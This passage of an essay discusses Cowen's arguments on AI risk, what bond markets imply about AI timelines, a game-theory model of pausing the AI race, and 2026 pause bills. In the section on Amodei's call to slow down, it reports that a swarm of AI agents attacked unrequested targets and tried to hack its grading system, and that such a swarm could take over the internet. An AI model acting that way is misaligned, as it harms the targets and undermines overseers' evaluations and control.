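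No one can therefore collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Cowen could reply that if other traders become frightened before then, an investor can profit by selling long-term bonds now and buying them back at a lower price once the fear spreads. That would work, but it depends on when other people change their minds, which an investor could misjudge even while being right about the danger.

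The risk of extinction does affect how much people want to save, so bonds are a better place to look for it than shares. Six days after Yglesias's post, Cowen (2026) linked in *Wednesday assorted links* to a comment on X that makes this point. The commenter asks why anyone would lend at 5% if the only possible outcomes were a stock boom and never being repaid.

### What interest rates should show

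Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) develop the idea in full in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, and thank Cowen among others for conversations about it. They look at the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. Fewer people then want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

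The argument uses a standard formula. With extinction as a separate term, which Chow and colleagues fold into impatience, it is:

r ≈ ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. The remaining term, γ, measures how much people dislike having a lot in some years and little in others. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, the formula gives these rates:

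| Expected growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 0% | 11% |
| 30% | 0% | 31% |
| 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 7% | 0% | 8% |

High interest rates could reflect expectations of either fast growth or extinction. A rate of 8%, for example, could mean that traders expect growth of 7% or that they see a 5% chance of extinction every year. Share prices don't reliably distinguish the two either. Extinction risk lowers them, but Chow and colleagues show that faster growth can raise or lower them, because it also raises interest rates, which make future profits worth less today.

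To test the link with growth, they used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth over the next 10 to 20 years was faster when real interest rates were higher. They concede that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. But they found similar results when they used inflation forecasts from 89 countries and when they looked at how rates responded to bursts of valuable patents.

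Real rates are now high by recent standards. *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026) reports that the 30-year American real rate reached its highest level in nearly 25 years at an auction in August 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* puts the 10-year real rate at 2.64% in September, up from 2.04% in May. Yet the formula gives 3% even with ordinary growth of 2% and no risk of extinction.

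That is strong evidence that traders don't expect an imminent explosion, but much weaker evidence that they don't see a moderate chance of one. Suppose traders were certain that growth would stay at 2% for 20 years and then run at 10% for ten. On the same assumptions, the 30-year rate would be about 5.7%. If they gave that boom only a 10% chance, the rate would be about 3.2%, barely higher than with no boom.

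Modest risks of extinction are just as hard to detect in interest rates. Aschenbrenner's estimate of a 5% chance of existential catastrophe over 20 years comes to about a quarter of a percentage point a year, even if every catastrophe means extinction. If every trader agreed with him, real rates would be higher by only that much, and the 10-year rate moved more than twice as far between May and September 2026. The market test counts against the view that doom is both likely and close, but it reveals little about the smaller risks that many worried people have in mind.

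Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that interest rates are evidence against growth of 30%, or even 10%, any time soon, but that growth of 5% would be hard to infer from them. Klein (2026) is more willing to make such inferences. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* uses the productivity boom of the 1990s to argue that real rates are still lower than a lasting boom would make them. On either view, bond prices are not precise enough to distinguish Cowen's 2.5% from 3%.

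### What the bond market has done

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term American yields fell around them, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The theory alone would imply the opposite, that rates rise when a new model shows that AI is advancing faster than people thought. Yet the falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

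Under a model like the one above, this means each release made traders expect slightly slower growth, or a slightly smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations. The gains from AI might go to people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to have less. Wealthy winners might save most of what they gain. Or AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. In all three cases, rates could fall even though traders expected faster growth, so it is risky to treat low rates as a forecast of slow progress.

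The rise in rates since 2020 is not good evidence for the simple theory. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the natural real rate, the level that would prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. It has risen by about 1 percentage point, but their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. They built on Andrews and Farboodi's work, so their result does not independently confirm it. Traders may also learn about AI gradually between releases, which these windows would miss. Halperin attributes the rise in market rates mainly to central banks fighting inflation. He adds that companies borrowing to build data centres are probably also pushing rates up, which could happen whatever savers believe about the future.

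Another objection appeared on Cowen's blog weeks before he cited market prices as evidence. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that growth also brings better things to buy. If a dollar will buy something far more valuable in 20 years, such as a treatment that adds a decade of healthy life, people may save more today, and interest rates may fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. The link between extinction risk and interest rates would survive, because people who expect to be dead have no reason to save for new goods.

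Even if we read prices perfectly, they would show only what traders believe. Chow and colleagues said in their 2023 post that low interest rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly wrong. Traders have strong reasons to correct mispricing when doing so will pay off soon, but weaker ones when the payoff is far away. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin compares this to betting on a presidential election four years ahead. Hopeless candidates' odds can stay far too high because betting against them ties up money for years.

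Aschenbrenner, one of the worried people, has tried anyway. He started a hedge fund after his debate with Halperin inspired the original post. According to Halperin in 2025, the fund reportedly held about $1.5 billion and had returned 47%. Aschenbrenner expects interest rates to rise eventually, as bond traders start to take AI into account.

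## Pause proposals and the race to build AI

Cowen's 2023 essay on existential risk also argues against stopping AI development. He imagines a reader asking whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. Cowen replies that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the old stability is ending anyway, and that a country that halts AI might gain nothing. He adds that waiting would mean a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He sees no prospect of countries stopping together, since they can't revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or end the war in Ukraine.

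Cowen takes his reasoning about China only one step, arguing that China would carry on if America paused, so America should carry on too. He doesn't ask what China would do if it could confirm that America had stopped, or whether Chinese leaders might be reasoning the same way about America.

### Why the chief executives keep racing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months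 a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He wants companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others can check whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, so this is a pause only in the broad sense of an agreed slowdown.

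Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf is wary of letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls the labs' agreement a rare moment but adds that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

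A few days after Amodei's essay appeared, Cowen's *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026) took up "all the talk of pause". Cowen doesn't name the essay, but he very likely had it in mind. He quotes his own Free Press column on an AI slowdown, which draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk. Each believes the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. So Cowen thinks people should believe these men when they say they want to help the world. In his view, they worry about safety but worry more about someone else winning.

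That is how he explains why companies talk about a pause while spending more and more on computing power. Cowen calls this spending "the real variable to watch" and says that any theory that can't account for it is failing. He sees this as ordinary competition with much higher stakes than usual. He doesn't use the phrase "solve for the equilibrium" in the post, but he names actors, describes their aims and predicts how they will behave.

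### A game with two developers

The situation Cowen describes can be written as a small game in which two developers each choose whether to race or pause. The numbers are illustrative and are not Cowen's. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your rival's.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets you 4 instead of 3 if your rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if your rival races. Racing is the best reply either way, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both to race although each would get 3 instead of 2 if both paused.

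So far, racing has carried no danger in this example. Now suppose that if either developer races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe in which each loses L. Each developer then loses pL on average, even if it has paused.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 3, 3 | −pL, 4 − pL |
| You race | 4 − pL, −pL | 2 − pL, 2 − pL |

Once pL reaches 1, you gain nothing by racing against a rival who has paused, because 4 − pL is no more than 3. Mutual pause is then an equilibrium. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, however large pL becomes, because if your rival is racing, you face the danger whatever you do, and pausing only lowers your payoff by another 2 points.

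Cowen's 2023 argument has the same form. He says upheaval is coming anyway, so a country should at least get some benefit from it. That is right for someone who is sure the other side will race, but it doesn't follow that the other side has to. If the danger is large enough, two governments that both reason this way are like depositors in a bank run, each making the other's fear come true by racing.

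In this game, pausing is better if you think the chance that your rival will pause is above 2/(1 + pL).

| Expected loss from a race (pL) | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | No level is enough |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 20% |

A pause requires less trust in the rival when the race looks more dangerous. Someone who puts pL below 1 would race even if the rival were certain to pause, so there is little point in offering that person better guarantees that the rival will.

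A penalty can replace trust. If a developer loses more than 2 extra points for racing, pausing is the best reply even to a rival who races, and the race equilibrium disappears. The penalty has to be larger if cheats can hide, and must be above 4 points if inspectors catch only half of them.

The assumption that the danger is the same whether one developer races or both do favours racing. If a lone developer were less dangerous because it had no rival close behind, stopping alone would give you some protection. You would then stop, even if your rival kept racing, when doing so cut your expected loss by more than 2.

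### What spending on computing can show

If two developers both put pL at 3, each ends up with −1 when both race and 3 when both pause, so each would gain four points from an agreement they could rely on. Until they have one, and as long as each expects the other to race, both will buy as many chips as they can, just like developers who think the danger is nonsense. Spending therefore shows what companies do under present rules, but not what they would do under an agreement that outsiders could verify.

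Cowen's account of the rivalry even gives the chief executives a reason to want such an agreement. Someone who dreads a rival's victory would put the payoff for pausing alone well below 0, say at −4. That makes the race harder to stop, since the penalty now has to exceed 6, but it doesn't make a mutual pause less attractive. The other half of Cowen's account does make it less attractive, because a chief executive who thinks his own victory would be best for the world gets more than 4 from racing alone and so has more reason to cheat.

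Spending is also a poor measure of whether anyone has slowed down. Companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so a company could follow Amodei's plan and keep buying them. Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, write that a market crash in November wiped out some $3 trillion, and they expect data centres to grow more slowly. They attribute the trouble in AI stocks to investors' realization that revenue was unlikely to match investment. In October the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If construction does slow for that reason, budget cuts will look like a pause to anyone watching Cowen's variable.

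A more telling test would be whether companies accept checks that could catch them cheating. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from general release and let people working on cyber defence use it first. Restraint and the high cost of running the model could both explain this decision, and outsiders could not tell how much each mattered. Mowshowitz, in *AI #162*, took the episode as a sign that Anthropic's written safety policy is in practice a "trust me" document. Such a document gives rivals no reason to slow down. Evaluators with the same access as employees might give them one, but only if every leading company lets the evaluators in.

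### Would rivals comply?

A government can impose the penalty within its own country, but advocates of a pause also have to explain why a rival country would accept it, and they have often been vague about this.

Aschenbrenner agreed with Cowen in 2023 that the United States had to beat China, but he didn't accept that the only choice left was to go ahead and take the risk. He compared the AI debate to the one about Covid, in which one camp wanted lockdowns forever and the other wanted to let the virus spread unchecked, while the people who did the most good worked on speeding up vaccines. For AI, he wanted a crash programme on alignment, with billions of dollars and the best researchers. He also wanted the main labs to let independent auditors test powerful new models, and to hold back any model that could do catastrophic damage and failed its safety checks.

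Aschenbrenner rejects a halt using an equilibrium argument that is more careful than Cowen's. He argues that arms control lasts if nobody can gain much by breaking out of it. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by building a few more. An agreement is unstable if it leaves everyone with almost nothing, or if the technology is changing fast, because a crash programme can then overtake everybody. Aschenbrenner thinks a halt to AI would be unstable because better chips and algorithms make powerful models easier to build every year, so some rogue actor could soon pass the leaders if they stopped.

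This argument is strong against a long halt but weaker against a short one. Aschenbrenner allowed for a temporary pause after an "AI-equivalent of 9/11" or credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe. He opposed a six-month pause in 2023, which he expected companies to spend preparing for a bigger training run. Amodei has come to a similar view of 2023. He writes that models were then so simple that studying them to solve alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

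The EA Forum held a debate on pausing AI in September 2023. Thousands of people had signed an open letter that spring asking for a six-month pause, yet nobody in the debate defended one. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, so companies might make one sudden jump in AI capabilities at the end instead of several small ones. The companies that cared most about safety were the most likely to comply with a pause.

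Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, traced the likely responses to one further than most. She expected illegal labs to rent computers in countries that hadn't joined, and the researchers who cared least about safety to go to work for labs there. Governments outside the agreement would put more money into AI while they had the chance. As those countries caught up, voters and companies in the pausing countries would demand that the pause be lifted, and it might end so suddenly that it did more harm than good.

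Each of these responses is plausible, but Belrose lists only those that would undermine the pause. Governments that had joined would respond too. Supporters wanted them to track high-performance chips and block their export to countries that stayed out. David Manheim, who defended a pause, pointed to the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short. Cowen's list of failed international efforts leaves out cases like these.

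Some participants preferred to wait until dangerous AI was close and then pause for slightly less time than the West's lead over China. But nobody knows when that moment will come or how long the lead will be. A commenter also objected to treating "the West" and "China" as two players in a strategy game, when companies were building the technology and governments were mostly watching. This distinction affects the first step of the method, because a government can fine companies but not other governments.

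Scott Alexander argued in response to the debate that a country can negotiate a treaty without pausing first, and sign only if enough others do. In the game, that removes the risk of pausing alone. If both sides sign and comply, they get the payoff for a mutual pause. If either refuses, both keep racing, as they would have anyway. Neither loses by offering to sign, so Cowen's doubts about whether governments would agree matter less than whether they could detect cheating afterwards. Inspectors could probably find a huge data centre, but they would have a harder time once better algorithms let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. This is another reason to expect a short pause to hold better than a long one.

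Policy writers also reason this way about smaller countries, without using Cowen's phrase. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes what might happen if a middle power tried to build its own leading AI system. The United States would probably try to stop it with tariffs, less intelligence sharing or a block on Nvidia chips. The middle powers could respond by threatening to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory, which American chip supplies depend on, until Washington agreed to a "cooperative chip-sharing equilibrium". Leicht doubts this will happen, because politicians are months behind events and every month of delay makes a deal harder to reach. The threat would also have to be believable, and carrying it out would hurt Dutch and Korean exporters.

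### A rough tie

Cowen would like the race to end in a rough tie among Meta, Google and the companies of Amodei, Altman and Musk, in a market that stays highly competitive. A tie would keep any one of them from gaining the unchecked power that the others fear. But it would also mean that no company could pause to work on safety without falling behind. A company with a year's lead could stop for six months and still be first.

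The number of companies sharing the lead may affect how carefully they work. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a working paper on this question by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. The paper suggests that market structure, incentives and public policy may determine whether developers put speed or safety first.

A slowdown could help or hurt Cowen's tie, depending on who has to slow down. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics fear a slowdown would strengthen the leading labs just as many others are trying to catch up. That would happen if the same limits on progress applied to everyone. If the limits applied only to the most advanced models, smaller companies could keep improving until they reached the limit, and the gap between companies would narrow.

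Even a perfect tie might leave a few people with a great deal of power. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Roger Myerson (2026) worries that AI will replace the people who process information inside companies and governments, so that fewer people direct larger organizations. Five such companies could compete fiercely and still dominate everyone else. Myerson, a game theorist and Nobel laureate in economics, thinks that society could encourage higher safety standards without formal regulation, and that the leading nations have the greatest need for caution because they will use the technology first. Informal standards could work in the game because a penalty works no matter who imposes it. Insurers that refused to cover a reckless developer, or large customers that refused to buy from it, could do part of a regulator's job, though they would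 have little influence over a developer funded by its government.

### Would a slowdown sink the economy?

A reader asked Yglesias whether an international agreement to slow AI would burst the AI bubble and wreck the economy, and whether politicians would therefore keep racing. Yglesias objects to what he calls "partial equilibrium thinking", in which people notice that data-centre construction accounts for a very large share of recent growth, subtract it, and conclude that growth would collapse. He suspects that the Trump administration reasoned this way when it decided to present itself as the AI industry's greatest friend.

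Subtracting data centres' contribution from growth assumes that the people and resources now used to build them would otherwise sit idle. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an economy grows by 2% a year and data centres supply half of that. Subtraction leaves 1%. But electricians could wire hospitals instead, and investors could lend to someone else. If other projects make up three quarters of the loss, growth is 1.75%.

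Yglesias is right about the method, but we need evidence to know how much the other projects would replace, and how quickly. A factory that makes AI chips cannot switch to making bricks, and a sudden halt would leave many people out of work before new projects started. Shareholders would lose money at once, whatever happened to growth later. His answer therefore addresses the economic half of the reader's question better than the political half, because a president facing an election may care more about a falling stock market this month than about where electricians are working in two years.

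### Pause bills in December 2026

The United States had no pause law in early December 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by Reason in November, reports that Casar also wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

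President Trump had said that no regulation was needed. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls that position foolish but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either. The politics shifted in November, when Democrats swept the midterm elections. MacCarthy and Klaus consider the backlash against data centres a crucial factor in those victories.

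Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to changing the payoffs in the game. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would not cover a Chinese developer training its models in China. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. Amodei has warned that a swarm could take over the internet before then, some time between March and September 2027.
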